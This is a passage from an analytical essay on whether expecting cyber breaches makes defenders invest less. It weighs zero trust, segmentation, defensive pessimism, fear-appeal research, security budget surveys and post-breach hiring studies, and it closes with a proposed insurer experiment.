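Either false confidence or a willingness to accept more risk could explain both slower patching and a security leader's statement that AI tools have made the company accept more risk. Asking defenders how likely they think a breach is would help distinguish the two explanations, because those who feel protected should give a lower estimate than those who have accepted more risk.

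Asking defenders what level of risk they accept is harder, since many people would say that no breach is acceptable. It would be better to ask a team how many hours offline it would tolerate to cut the yearly chance of a breach from 20% to 10%, and to repeat the question a year later. Because the question specifies the risk, a team that merely feels safer should give about the same answer both times. A team that has come to accept more risk should tolerate fewer hours the second time.

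An experimenter could also remove the feeling of protection. If hired testers get past the new monitoring system and show the team how they did it, a team that had relied on the system should start patching and checking more. A team that already thought a breach was likely should change much less, unless the test shows that the risk is higher than even its new limit. Researchers could get a similar measure by counting how often people check a system after an attack, provided they had recorded beforehand how protected those people felt.

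A manager should respond to false confidence by testing the tools honestly. To lower the level of risk people accept, Wilde would change the incentives, and he prefers rewarding people for going without accidents to punishing them for specific risky acts. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports that such rewards work well in factories and other workplaces, though they are known to lead people to hide minor accidents. This doesn't trouble Wilde much because serious accidents are hard to hide. But an intruder can stay unnoticed on a network for months, and a security team with a bonus for every quarter without a breach would have a reason not to look. A manager applying Wilde's remedy to security would do better to reward the team for installing patches on time and for finding intruders, including testers hired to break in.

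## The case that expecting breaches improves defense

Defenders who say a breach is a matter of "when, not if" often mean it as a reason to prepare. They think a company confident of keeping every intruder out will build a strong outer defense and neglect everything behind it, while one that expects a breach can arrange its systems so that a single stolen password doesn't open everything, and can practice getting an attacker out. The rule "assume breach" is based on this reasoning.

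### From a hard shell to zero trust

Company networks traditionally relied on a perimeter firewall to filter traffic from the internet, while machines inside the network largely trusted each other. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), an official NIST guidance document, traces doubts about this arrangement to US military planners and to the Jericho Forum, a group that publicized the limits of a single perimeter in 2004.

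The alternative became known as zero trust. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) takes its title from an old industry saying that a network should be like an M&M, crunchy outside and soft inside. A perimeter gives little protection against people who hold valid passwords. One of the paper's examples is Philip Cummings, a help desk worker at a company that supplied software to credit bureaus, who sold credit reports to a crime ring. He left in 2000, but the thieves kept downloading reports until 2002 on a laptop he had programmed for them. They stole about 30,000 identities before Ford's credit company, a customer of the bureaus, noticed.

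In December 2010, while WikiLeaks was publishing secret US diplomatic cables, Debora Plunkett of the National Security Agency (NSA) said the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in," Fox News reported. Plunkett expected the most sophisticated intruders to go unnoticed, but still concluded that the agency should keep adjusting its systems and auditing them for intruders. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, applied the rule to the leaked cables. The soldier who copied them was at a base in Iraq and had no need to read messages about Russia, but the network let anyone inside it read everything.

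Governments now give the same advice about AI. In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand told business leaders that "breaches will occur" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026).

### What the rule asks defenders to do

Rose and colleagues compare an ordinary network to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and then move freely around the boarding area. Zero trust moves the checks as close as possible to each thing worth protecting, so the area in which everyone is trusted becomes very small.

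Suppose an employee tries to open the payroll database. Even if the employee is in the company's office, software checks who is asking, whether the device is patched, and whether the time and place of the request are normal. If it approves the request, it opens a connection to that database alone, with no more access than the job requires. The employee needs separate approval for anything else. The software keeps checking during the session and can end it if something looks wrong.

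These limits reduce what a thief can do with one stolen account. Because an intruder may already be inside, defenders also have to hunt for intruders rather than just wait for an alarm. Kindervag wanted companies to inspect and record traffic inside their networks as well as traffic coming in. Defenders have to rehearse their response too, so that nobody is restoring a backup for the first time during a real attack.

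Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) describes how the company uses its own staff to practice for breaches. A red team attacks Microsoft's live systems, and a blue team tries to find and remove it. In iTnews' *How Microsoft uses wargames to fight attackers*, John Walton, a security manager at Microsoft, said the blue team isn't told whether an intruder is a colleague, so it treats each one as real until it can tell. If the blue team misses the red team for too long, the red team deliberately triggers a response. The two teams then compare what one attacked with what the other found, and fix the gaps. Walton also measured how long the blue team took to detect the intrusion, contain it and repair the damage.

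These are the kind of drills that might protect a team against helplessness, since a blue team sees its own actions end an intrusion.

### One intrusion in two networks

In a hypothetical company with 400 laptops, a clerk in the accounts department opens a malicious attachment. The attacker takes over the clerk's laptop and wants to reach the backups, because a company without backups is more likely to pay a ransom. The table shows how the attack proceeds in a flat network, where every machine can contact every other, and in a segmented one, divided into zones with checks between them.

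| What the attacker tries | Flat network | Segmented network |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting other machines | The laptop can reach all of them | The laptop can reach only email, printing and the accounts program |
| Using the laptop's administrator password | It works on all 400 laptops | It works on this laptop only |
| Stealing a network administrator's login | One is still in the memory of a laptop that IT repaired last week | Administrators log in only from separate machines |
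| Deleting the backups | The stolen login allows it | The backup server refuses the connection, and one copy is offline |

The attacker can delete the backups and lock every machine in the flat network by the evening, but gets only the clerk's email and invoices in the segmented one. That breach could still hurt customers whose details are in those files. But a clerk's laptop has no reason to contact hundreds of other machines, so its refused connections stand out, and an analyst can disconnect the laptop.

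None of the barriers has to be very good. Suppose the attacker needs three moves to get from the laptop to the backups. In the flat network, each move has a 95% chance of working and a 5% chance of being noticed, so the attacker has a (0.95 × 0.95)³, or about 74%, chance of getting through unseen. If segmentation cuts each move's chance of working to 50% and raises its chance of being noticed to 30%, the attacker's chance falls to (0.5 × 0.7)³, or about 4%. These numbers are invented and assume that the moves succeed or fail independently. If one product controls all the barriers and the attacker knows a flaw in it, they may all fail together. This is a more serious worry now that AI models find thousands of such flaws.

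Segmentation also gives defenders who expect a breach a reason not to give up. Let p be the chance of a breach in a year and L the loss it causes. A precaution that lowers p by Δp is worth Δp × L, which can be tiny when a company faces so many attacks that stopping one barely changes p. A precaution that lowers the loss by ΔL is worth p × ΔL, which grows as a breach becomes more likely. If a breach would cost $10 million, halving the damage is worth $1 million a year when p is 20%, and $4.5 million when p is 90%.

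An executive who is convinced a breach is coming has more reason to pay for segmentation and backups. This is probably the optimists' best answer to rational fatalism, though it doesn't help a company protecting a single secret.

### Organizations that go looking for failure

The optimists can also point to research on high-reliability organizations, such as nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work under difficult conditions with unusually few accidents. Weick and Sutcliffe argue in *Managing the Unexpected* that other businesses should learn to work in the same "mindful" way. They consider dealing with everyday problems one of the best investments a company can make, even though managers complain that it keeps them from more important matters, because small problems can grow into a crisis if people ignore them.

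The habit most relevant to security is a preoccupation with failure. Staff in these organizations worry that something is already going wrong unnoticed, and they treat a small error as information about the whole system. They are also slow to accept simple explanations, and in an emergency they let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank.

NASA's engineers showed roughly the opposite of a preoccupation with failure when they took burned O-rings as reassurance. Suppose a security team that expects breaches finds a thief using an employee's password. It could reset the password, remark that these things happen, and close the case. A team preoccupied with failure would also try to learn from the breach, by asking how the thief got the password, why the second login check didn't stop the thief, and whether other accounts have the same weakness.

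Unlike accident histories, these studies cover organizations chosen for their good safety records, so they can't show how many others had the same habits and suffered disasters anyway. An aircraft carrier's crew also lands planes all day and sees immediately when something goes wrong, while network defenders may not notice an intruder for months. The psychologist James Reason said such organizations assume that each day will be a bad one, but he admitted that this unease is hard to keep up when the feared event has never happened or happened long ago.

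### Pessimism that helps people prepare

Some individuals also do better by expecting the worst, a strategy psychologists call defensive pessimism. They set low expectations and then imagine in detail what could go wrong, which gives them a list of things to prevent. *Defensive Pessimism, Anxiety, and the Complexity of Evaluating Self-Regulation* (Norem, 2008) gives the example of an anxious business traveler who pictures heavy traffic, a lost suitcase and a canceled hotel booking. The traveler then leaves early, carries a spare suit and calls the hotel.

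The first experiment in *Defensive pessimism* (Norem and Cantor, 1986) indicated that some people use low expectations to keep their anxiety from becoming debilitating, although earlier research had linked both anxiety and low expectations to worse performance. In the second experiment, interfering with this strategy made these people perform worse, while those allowed to keep using it did not suffer.

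Later experiments, which Norem reviews, support this. Defensive pessimists scored lower and felt more anxious when researchers distracted them before a task than when they had worked through the possible outcomes. Relaxing or picturing success also made them do worse. But people who normally avoid dwelling on the future did worse when they had to imagine possible outcomes, so making a calm, competent analyst picture catastrophes may not help.

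The evidence is mixed. *The Effect of Encouragement on Defensive Pessimism as an Anxiety Amplifier*, a Vanderbilt University study, gave participants three sets of 15 anagrams and failed to reproduce the finding that encouragement harms defensive pessimists. Defensive pessimists nearly always report more stress than optimists, and an early study of college students found that their grades were slightly lower than optimists' by the third year. Norem points out that this study didn't account for their initial stress.

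Defenders probably benefit most from listing the specific ways a breach could happen. If they predict that "someone will steal our supplier's password and use it to reach the billing server," they can change what the supplier can reach. "We will be breached" is too general to suggest a change. Norem and Cantor, in *Anticipatory and Post Hoc Cushioning Strategies*, also describe a benefit of low expectations that requires no list: they protect a person's self-esteem in case of failure. A head of security who keeps predicting a breach can get similar protection even if the company never prepares, since nobody can later complain of not being warned.

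### When fear leads to action

In related work, communication researchers have studied why frightening messages lead some people to protect themselves and others to avoid thinking about the danger. In 1992 Kim Witte proposed an explanation called the extended parallel process model. In this model, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they become afraid, and what they do next depends on their perceived efficacy.

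People with high perceived efficacy try to control the danger, while those with low perceived efficacy try to control their fear by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or dismissing whoever warned them. So a warning about AI attackers might prompt a team with working backups to test them again, while a hospital's two-person IT department might stop reading the warnings. Unlike a rational fatalist, who will calmly say that a breach is likely, someone in denial will play down the risk or refuse to discuss it.

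Three meta-analyses of experiments on fear appeals, mostly about health, disagree about how much harm a warning does when it doesn't make people believe they can act effectively against the threat.

In their 2000 meta-analysis, Kim Witte and Mike Allen found that stronger fear appeals produced somewhat more change in attitudes, intentions and behavior, with correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.15. Strong fear appeals changed behavior most when combined with a high-efficacy message, and produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoidance, when combined with a low-efficacy message.

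Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok objected in 2013 that few experiments could test the model properly. They included only those that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured actual behavior, which left six studies. Raising the threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high, by about 0.31 standard deviations, and raising efficacy changed it only when the threat was high, by about 0.71.

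Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2015, from 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals worked about twice as well when they included a statement about efficacy (0.43 standard deviations against 0.21), but they still worked without one, and the team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

The reviews disagree partly because they counted different things. Tannenbaum and colleagues included attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behavior. People may also believe they can act even when a message doesn't include an efficacy statement. Most smokers who see a frightening poster, for example, already know they could try to quit. I trust the finding that all three reviews share, that fear works better when people have something effective to do. The claim that fear alone makes people behave worse has much weaker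 support, although the pandemic experiment by Akesson and colleagues points slightly in that direction.

Tests in computer security are fewer and mostly involve ordinary users. Allen Johnston and Merrill Warkentin reported in 2010 that people who thought spyware was more severe had less confidence in anti-spyware software and in their own ability to use it. If defenders react the same way, a frightening warning could weaken the confidence they need to act on it. In 2019 René van Bavel and colleagues published an online experiment with 2,024 people in five European countries. Some were warned about the harm an attack could do, and others were told how to reduce their risk. Both messages made people behave more securely, but the advice worked better, and adding the warning to it did not improve the result.

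Professional defenders know more than these participants and constantly hear about threats, so they probably need even less additional fear. The Five Eyes statement fits the research better than a bare slogan because it follows its warning with a list of actions. Small organizations may doubt that they can carry out those actions, though.

### Ordinary defenses against fast attacks

In *Machine Speed is a lie*, Marcus Hutchins (2026), the researcher who stopped the WannaCry attack in 2017, rejects two claims that many defenders have heard: that AI attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. Defenders who believe both but can't afford AI products have good reason to feel powerless. Hutchins notes that attacks have been automatic for decades. In 2003, the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the program had reached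 almost every vulnerable system. Nobody could have organized a response in that time, so only protection already in place could help.

The defenses Hutchins recommends are old, and none needs AI. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* lists them as segmentation, automatic quarantine of infected machines, regular replacement of passwords and keys, and Windows features that protect stored logins and give each machine its own administrator password. These defenses block the attacker's next step, so working faster doesn't help an intruder who, for example, can't reach the backup server.

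The same post accepts these recommendations but disputes Hutchins's claim that most criminals aren't using generative AI. It cites an amateur who used Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to breach at least 14 companies. Hutchins wrote in September, before the surge of October 2026, and his assurance that no "cyber-apocalypse" was near looks weaker now. His advice doesn't depend on that assurance, because blocking the connection between two machines slows both human attackers and AI agents, unless the agent finds a flaw in the control that blocks it.

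### Whether the rule excuses neglect

Critics of "when, not if" worry that companies will take it as permission to stop trying to prevent attacks, and some advocates have given them reason to. Fier (2022), in *Even the most experienced cyber professionals agree*, advises security staff to focus on hygiene and resilience "instead of" preventing breaches. Fier worked for Darktrace, which sells software for detecting intruders. Walton said "we're not trying to prevent it", but he was describing the purpose of Microsoft's exercises. In its own account of the strategy, Microsoft calls prevention a critical part of any organization's operations.

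Leigh McMullen, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, went further in 2026 and advised security leaders to judge success by resilience rather than prevention (reported in Davison, 2026, *CISOs can seize moments of opportunity among the AI chaos*). McMullen reasons that a company can test how quickly it recovers but cannot prove that it has prevented every attack. If the company limits the damage and keeps its important operations running, the result for the business is much the same as preventing the breach. Gartner wants each company to decide in advance how much disruption it will accept.

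This is sensible for a factory that needs its machines running again but wrong for stolen medical records, because no recovery plan can make them secret again and the patients bear most of the harm. A threshold for acceptable disruption can also drift, as NASA's standard for O-rings did. For example, a company might raise its limit from four hours offline to eight after a bad incident.

The economics also partly support the critics. When a company halves the loss from a breach, preventing one is worth half as much, so the company can reasonably spend somewhat less on prevention. But it can't neglect prevention altogether, because if it then lets the yearly chance of a breach double from 20% to 40%, its expected loss is the same as before.

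Most official guidance recommends both preventing breaches and preparing for them. The Five Eyes agencies tell leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be exposed, patch faster, replace unsupported software and strengthen logins, and also to rehearse for a breach. *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC (2026), recommends frequent patching alongside segmentation and monitoring. Lou Eichenbaum, a former chief information officer at the US Interior Department who now works for a security vendor, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Cyber Experts Highlight Zero Trust’s Role Against AI Threats* that defenders should still do everything they can to prevent a breach, but plan as if one has happened.

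### Results from organizations that adopted it

Surprisingly little evidence shows that expecting breaches works in practice, given how common the advice is. NIST worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example zero trust systems. The project showed that organizations can build them from commercial products, but it didn't measure whether those organizations suffer less from attacks.

In 2021, IBM's yearly study of breached organizations put the average cost of a breach at $3.28 million for organizations with mature zero trust and $5.04 million for those without any. Zero trust may not explain the whole gap, because organizations that complete such a complicated project probably have better staff and bigger budgets to begin with. IBM also sells security services. And because the study covers only organizations that had a breach, it can't show whether adopters had fewer breaches, or whether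 they neglected prevention and had more.

No published study seems to have followed similar organizations before and after they adopted the rule of expecting breaches. A large company could run a fair test by introducing segmentation and regular drills at half its offices, chosen at random, a year before the rest. Hired attackers who didn't know which offices had changed could then try to break into every office. If the optimists are right, the attackers should reach fewer machines at the changed offices, and staff there should detect them sooner. If the critics are right as well, the attackers should find it easier to get into those offices.

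## Whether defenders who expect breaches invest less

The five accounts make different predictions about what defenders do when they think the threat is growing.

| Account | Spending | Everyday effort |
|---|---|---|
| Learned helplessness | Changes little, because the executives who set budgets rarely suffer the defeats | Falls after repeated defeats and stays low even when a working defense appears |
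| Rational fatalism | Rises at first, then falls once the risk seems very high | The same, especially for fixes that staff make one at a time |
| Habituation | Rises after an incident and slips back, with a smaller rise each time | Falls as alarms keep coming to nothing |
| An accepted level of risk | Rises until the risk feels acceptable again | Rises, then relaxes once people feel protected |
| Better preparation | Rises, mostly for detection, containment and recovery | Rises, with more drills and more searching for intruders |

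Only rational fatalism clearly predicts that a company will cut its security budget because the threat got worse, and only when the risk already looks extreme. Steady budget growth would therefore be evidence against rational fatalism, but it would be little evidence about whether analysts feel helpless or standards are drifting.

### What security leaders say about themselves

The survey closest to this question is weak evidence. In July 2026 ManageEngine, which sells IT management and security software, polled 700 IT and security leaders in the United States and Canada who had all been through an incident or breach. Of these, 33% called a major incident inevitable whatever their defenses, 18% said that expecting incidents had reduced urgency, and 22% described their teams as desensitized because incidents are so common.

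Most of the 33% who thought an incident was inevitable were also confident in their organization's security, so the figure is a poor count of fatalists. Overall, 91% of the leaders surveyed were confident, so even if all the other 9% thought an incident was inevitable, at least 70% of those who thought so were confident. They may have expected to catch an intruder early or recover quickly. If respondents could give only one answer, as ManageEngine's wording suggests, the 18% who reported less urgency were different people from the 33%.

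The answers about attention fit habituation better. Most respondents (80%) said the extra attention after an incident lasted one to six months before other priorities took over. Only 8% said security became a permanent priority, and 44% had made no structural or strategic change. But when ManageEngine asked what prevented lasting improvement, the most common answers were competing business priorities (25%) and budget constraints (23%), followed by security fatigue (20%). A company can lose interest in security because of other business demands, such as a product launch, rather than habituation.

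Fifty-five percent of respondents said AI had made them more willing to accept cyber risk. This looks more like the false confidence of the Munich taxi drivers than resignation, because 81% also said AI had made decisions easier, and 67% always or often acted on its recommendations without further checks.

ManageEngine has a commercial interest in customers worrying about complacency. Its survey covered only organizations that had already had an incident, so it has no comparison group, and it did not link respondents' beliefs to their organizations' budgets.

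In the 2026 edition of IBM's yearly study of breached organizations, 64% planned to spend more on security after their breach (IBM, 2026). Those breaches happened between March 2025 and February 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

In May 2026 the researchers surveyed the same 602 organizations again, and 456 replied. This time 85% said they planned to spend more after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in an attack. All of these organizations had recently been breached, and rational fatalism predicts that people who already thought the risk was extreme would respond by spending less.

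The gap between 64% and 85% is weak evidence, however. Organizations that worried about AI may have been more likely to reply, and only 356 of those that did had heard of such models. If the 85% refers to those 356, it amounts to about 300 organizations, or half of the original group. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) also notes that security teams quietly use the study to justify their next budget, and a plan to spend more doesn't commit an organization to doing so.

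More than half of the breached organizations planned to buy tools for securing and governing AI, an 88% increase on the year before, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Half already used AI agents to hunt for, respond to and contain intruders, but only 18% used agents to find and manage vulnerabilities. Organizations that expect breaches would reasonably put detection first, but critics of "when, not if" could see the same numbers as neglect of prevention.

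### What happened to budgets

The most useful series on actual spending comes from surveys of chief information security officers by IANS, a research and advisory firm, and the recruiters Artico Search. IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) drew on responses from 587 of these officers, and the 2026 survey covered 500 American security executives. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports the 2026 survey's growth figure, and *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the share of respondents whose budgets did not grow.

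| Year | Average growth in security budgets | Share of executives whose budget grew |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16% | 65% |
| 2022 | 17% | 78% |
| 2023 | 6% | 63% |
| 2024 | 8% | 62% |
| 2025 | 4% | 47% |
| 2026 | 5% | 45% |

Growth in security teams also slowed, from an average of 31% in 2022 to 7% in 2025, when just 11% of the executives considered their staff adequate. In 2026, 69% said they did not expect to cut existing staff because of AI.

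Budgets were still growing in 2026, but much more slowly than five years earlier, and most companies did not raise theirs. The timing of this slowdown does not fit the idea that defenders are giving up, because growth fell from 17% to 6% in 2023, three years before the AI-assisted attacks that alarmed them. IANS attributes that drop to rising inflation and interest rates, and the one in 2025 to an uncertain economy. In 2026, growth depended most on who owned the company and how well it was doing. Muncaster reports that 71% of companies with venture capital backing raised their security budgets, compared with 52% of publicly listed ones.

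In *Reinventing Cyber Budgeting*, Amoroso, Gobbi and colleagues (2026) call the flattening of security budgets normal for a maturing discipline. They write that some organizations gave their security teams effectively unlimited budgets between about 2012 and 2022, and that finance departments have now begun to treat security like any other part of IT. They are still concerned, because they think risk is rising dramatically while budgets stay flat.

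A smaller share of IT spending doesn't necessarily mean that companies are giving security less priority. In the IANS figures, security's share fell from 11.9% in 2024 to 10.9% in 2025, but security budgets grew that year. The share fell because IT budgets grew faster as companies bought AI and cloud services. Security spending stayed at 0.69% of company revenue. In a separate benchmark from RH-ISAC, through which retail and hospitality companies share information about threats, it rose from 0.57% of revenue to 0.75% in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*.

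Other surveys paint a much rosier picture than IANS does:

- In a survey of about 300 security leaders by the consultancy BCG, over 80% were still increasing budgets into 2027.
- Zhang and Colby (2026), in *The New Security Agenda*, surveyed 100 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees for the venture capital firm a16z. They found that 87% expected spending to rise in 2027, and only 4% expected to cut staff.
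- The staffing company ManpowerGroup found that 78% of senior technology leaders were raising security spending, according to WisBusiness' *Survey finds cybersecurity investments on the rise amid AI growth* (2026).

Consultants, investors and recruiters all benefit when this market grows, and the BCG and a16z figures partly reflect plans for next year. Some of the difference could still be real, because the IANS survey came out in mid-September 2026, before the PHP flaws and the theft from Binance, and companies may well have decided to spend more since then.

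Two of the surveys covered confidence as well as money. Three quarters of Canadian organizations raised their security spending in 2026, yet fewer than before thought their budgets were adequate, according to The Datatech Times' *CIRA survey* (2026). In ManpowerGroup's survey, the share of leaders who thought their risk strategy matched their readiness fell from 77% to 72%. So spending and pessimism can rise together. The Canadian answers are also evidence against fatalism, because people who call a budget inadequate presumably think a larger one would help.

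Pessimism among defenders coexisted with rising security spending more than a decade ago. *The Defender's Dilemma* (Libicki, Ablon and Webb, 2015), a study by the research institute RAND, drew on interviews with 18 chief information security officers, who generally felt that attackers had the upper hand and would keep it. Worldwide spending on security was approaching $70 billion a year and growing by 10 to 15% annually. Some of the officers thought their companies already spent enough, and others wanted to spend more.

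The budget figures rule out a general collapse in security spending as defenders became more pessimistic. Pessimism could still have done harm, because spending might have grown by 10% in 2026 instead of 5% if fewer executives had thought a breach was inevitable. Petro's fatalists also wouldn't be visible in total spending, because they keep buying products. Software's share of security budgets rose from 29% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, but enthusiasm for AI tools is a simpler explanation for this than despair.

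### What companies do after an attack

A successful attack gives a company a strong reason to expect another. If that expectation discouraged investment, victims should buy less protection afterwards than similar companies that had not been breached.

In *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) compared 102 American organizations that had publicly disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with organizations that had not, matching them by industry and approximate number of employees. They used a commercial database to see which security products each organization had in 2018 and in 2022.

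The researchers counted how many of five basic security functions each organization's products covered (identifying what it has, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding and recovering). In 2018, victims and matched organizations both covered about 1.5 functions on average. By 2022, victims covered 2.4 and matched organizations 1.9, so the attack seems to have added about half a function (0.47). The difference was clearer in the four product categories the researchers considered most important, such as firewalls and software that controls who can log in. Victims went from 1.3 of these categories to 1.9, while matched organizations stayed at about 1.4. Victims also added about 1.5 more products in total, but this result was not statistically significant.

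This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any change that affected both groups equally. But some organizations in the comparison group may have been attacked without disclosing it, which would make the true effect larger. The database also records which products organizations have, not how much they spend or how well they use them. Products bought during the alarm stay installed after it passes, and the victims were still ahead in 2022, at least a year after the attacks and probably two or more. Most of ManageEngine's respondents, by contrast, said that extra attention faded within six months.

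In a larger study, *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022) compared job advertising at 1,435 breached organizations with that at more than 87,000 organizations that had no recorded breach. They used about 200 million American job advertisements from 2010 to 2020 and public records of breaches. After a breach, an organization was about two percentage points more likely to advertise a security job in a given month, and the effect was largest three months after the announcement. Breaches of paper records and other physical data had no such effect, which makes it less likely that a general trend at the breached organizations explains the result.

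Organizations posted 31% more security jobs in the six months after a breach than in the six months before, but they also posted 26% more jobs overall, so the breach's effect on security hiring was small. Breached organizations were also about two percentage points more likely to advertise for lawyers and public relations staff. The extra security, legal and public relations hiring together came to roughly $62,000 a year in wages. Within security, the organizations looked mainly for people who detect and analyze threats, as one would expect of defenders who think another intruder will get in.

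Companies therefore invest somewhat more after an attack, which is evidence against the claim that a breach typically makes them give up. It is weaker evidence about whether expecting breaches reduces investment. A breach also reveals specific flaws, and insurers, customers and lawyers may demand that the company fix them, so it might have to invest even if its executives had become fatalists. One breach is also very different from the repeated defeats that produce helplessness.

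Experiencing a breach may not make people expect another. Søgnen, Szekeres and Snekkenes, in *Implementation of Information Security Controls Now or Later*, cite experiments by Rajivan and colleagues in which people who experienced cyberattacks then underestimated the risk of more. Some may have felt that having already been attacked made another attack less likely. If executives react the same way, studies of breached companies don't show how expecting a breach affects investment.

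Total spending can also hide changes in how companies invest. Wang and colleagues, cited by Hajizada and colleagues, found that companies spent more intensively on IT after a breach but started fewer new projects. This is an example of threat rigidity, the tendency of organizations under threat to fall back on what they already know, which is a form of caution rather than surrender. The ransomware victims may have done something similar when they shifted toward the largest security suppliers.

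A competitor's breach would be a cleaner test, because it makes an attack seem more likely without exposing the company's own flaws or drawing regulators' attention to it. There is little evidence on this, however. *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement* (Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum, 2023) reviews research suggesting that companies hold more cash after an attack on them or their peers, apparently to cover lawsuits and lost customers. Holding cash prepares a company for a breach but does not help prevent one. A study of Finnish security managers found that they copied each other's purchases, so a rise in spending after a competitor's breach could also be imitation.

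American states adopted breach disclosure laws at different times between 2002 and 2018, which created another natural experiment. Bana and colleagues cite a study by Greenwood and Vaaler that found no drop in the number or size of breaches after these laws took effect. Companies may still have invested in security, because a law that forces them to report breaches can raise the recorded count even while it reduces actual breaches.

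### When someone else bears the loss

Companies have a simpler reason than fatalism to underinvest. Customers bear much of the harm when thieves steal their data, so a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on protecting them.

Suppose a precaution costs $600,000 and cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 40% to 20%. A breach would cost the company $2 million and its customers $8 million. The precaution would prevent $2 million of expected harm a year, but only $400,000 of that would fall on the company. The company therefore declines to pay for it, even though its executives correctly believe it would halve the risk. In Gordon and Loeb's model, their calculation is sound, but the loss they use is too small because it leaves out the harm to customers.

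A $2 million fine for each breach would raise the precaution's value to the company to $800,000, which is more than it costs. A fatalistic executive who thinks the precaution would cut the risk only from 40% to 38% would value it at $40,000 without the fine and $80,000 with it, and would refuse it either way. A moderate change in penalties should therefore influence companies with weak incentives much more than fatalistic ones.

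Changes to British data protection law provided something like this test. From 2015, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, no longer had to prove substantial damage and distress to issue fines under the electronic privacy rules. In 2018, a new law raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Koutroumpis and colleagues used more than 5,000 of the regulator's actions to work out which industries were most exposed to it, then compared job advertisements in more and less exposed industries within the same local areas.

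In the exposed industries, the share of job advertisements asking for security skills rose by 26% relative to other industries between 2016 and 2018, and by up to 52% in 2019 and 2020. Companies that handled a lot of data accounted for the increase, while other companies showed no significant change. These effects are far larger than any in the budget surveys and hard to explain if executives thought security staff were useless. The tougher rules also reduced the number of new companies entering the exposed industries by up to 12% and increased closures by up to 13%.

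Some of the new staff may have been hired to satisfy the regulator rather than to stop attackers. Industries that hold a lot of personal data also had other reasons to worry in those years, such as the WannaCry attack. Even so, this is the best evidence in the section that financial incentives drive security investment, because the researchers could see what happened when the penalties changed.

The penalties for a breach are usually mild. A review by Richardson and colleagues, which Bana and colleagues summarize, found that a breach typically lowers a listed company's share value by about 0.3% for a short time, apart from a few catastrophic cases. In one survey, only 11% of people stopped dealing with a company after it lost their data. Companies also seem to announce breaches on busy news days, when fewer people will notice. When a breach did attract a lot of searches and press coverage,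 companies shifted their hiring away from lawyers and publicists toward security staff, as one would expect if embarrassment acts as a penalty.

*Three security invariants could prevent 65% of breaches* (2025), an essay published by APNIC, the organization that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, calls it rational for most chief executives to do the bare minimum on security, but its writer plainly isn't a fatalist. The writer, a security engineer who had worked at Google and the payments company Stripe, used AI to analyze about 70 breaches and estimated that three measures would have prevented more than 65% of them: physical security keys for logging in, limits on which outside addresses a company's servers can contact, and a rule that only approved software may run. That estimate may be too high because it depends on AI models judging incomplete public accounts with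 hindsight.

According to the essay, a company can offer each victim of a breach credit monitoring for a dollar or two a year. Britain also cut its proposed fines for British Airways from £183 million to £20 million and for the hotel group Marriott from £99 million to £18.4 million, partly because of the pandemic and partly because the companies had cooperated.

According to the essay, incentives are weak partly because data breaches are so common that everybody has them. This suggests that "when, not if" could do harm even if no defender believes that effort is futile. If customers, courts and regulators come to see breaches as bad luck that strikes every company sooner or later, they will punish companies less for breaches, and companies will have less reason to prevent them. The public's fatalism may then matter most. Nobody appears to have tested this.

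The incentive explanation accounts better for why security spending is too low than for why its growth slowed after 2022, since penalties did not obviously become milder in those years. It also applies less to ransomware, which stops the victim's own business, so a company that neglects its defenses can't as easily be passing the losses to someone else. That makes ransomware a good place for researchers to start looking for fatalism. Both explanations could also be true of the same company. In the example above, the fatalistic executive would still need the threat of a fine to justify the precaution, even after being shown that it halves the risk.

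When asked why their organizations put security aside, ManageEngine's respondents mostly cited incentives. Twenty-eight percent cited pressure to meet revenue or growth targets, and 26% cited deadlines. Another 27% said that people saw the risks as low or acceptable, which is nearly the opposite of thinking a breach is certain.

### An experiment with budget holders

To find out whether expecting a breach changes investment, researchers would have to change what budget holders expect and then measure what they spend. An insurer with thousands of corporate clients would be well suited to run this experiment because it has the data to make honest forecasts.

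In one possible study, an insurer would ask each company's budget holder for three estimates a few months before budgets are set: the chance of a serious breach next year, the chance if the security budget were a quarter larger, and how much of the loss the company would bear. The difference between the first two estimates shows how much the person thinks a larger budget would help. The insurer would then randomly divide the companies into three groups. One would receive no forecast, another would receive the breach rate among similar companies, and the third would receive that rate along with evidence of how much particular precautions reduce it. Over the following year, researchers would record the security budget each company approved, what it bought, and how quickly it installed patches.

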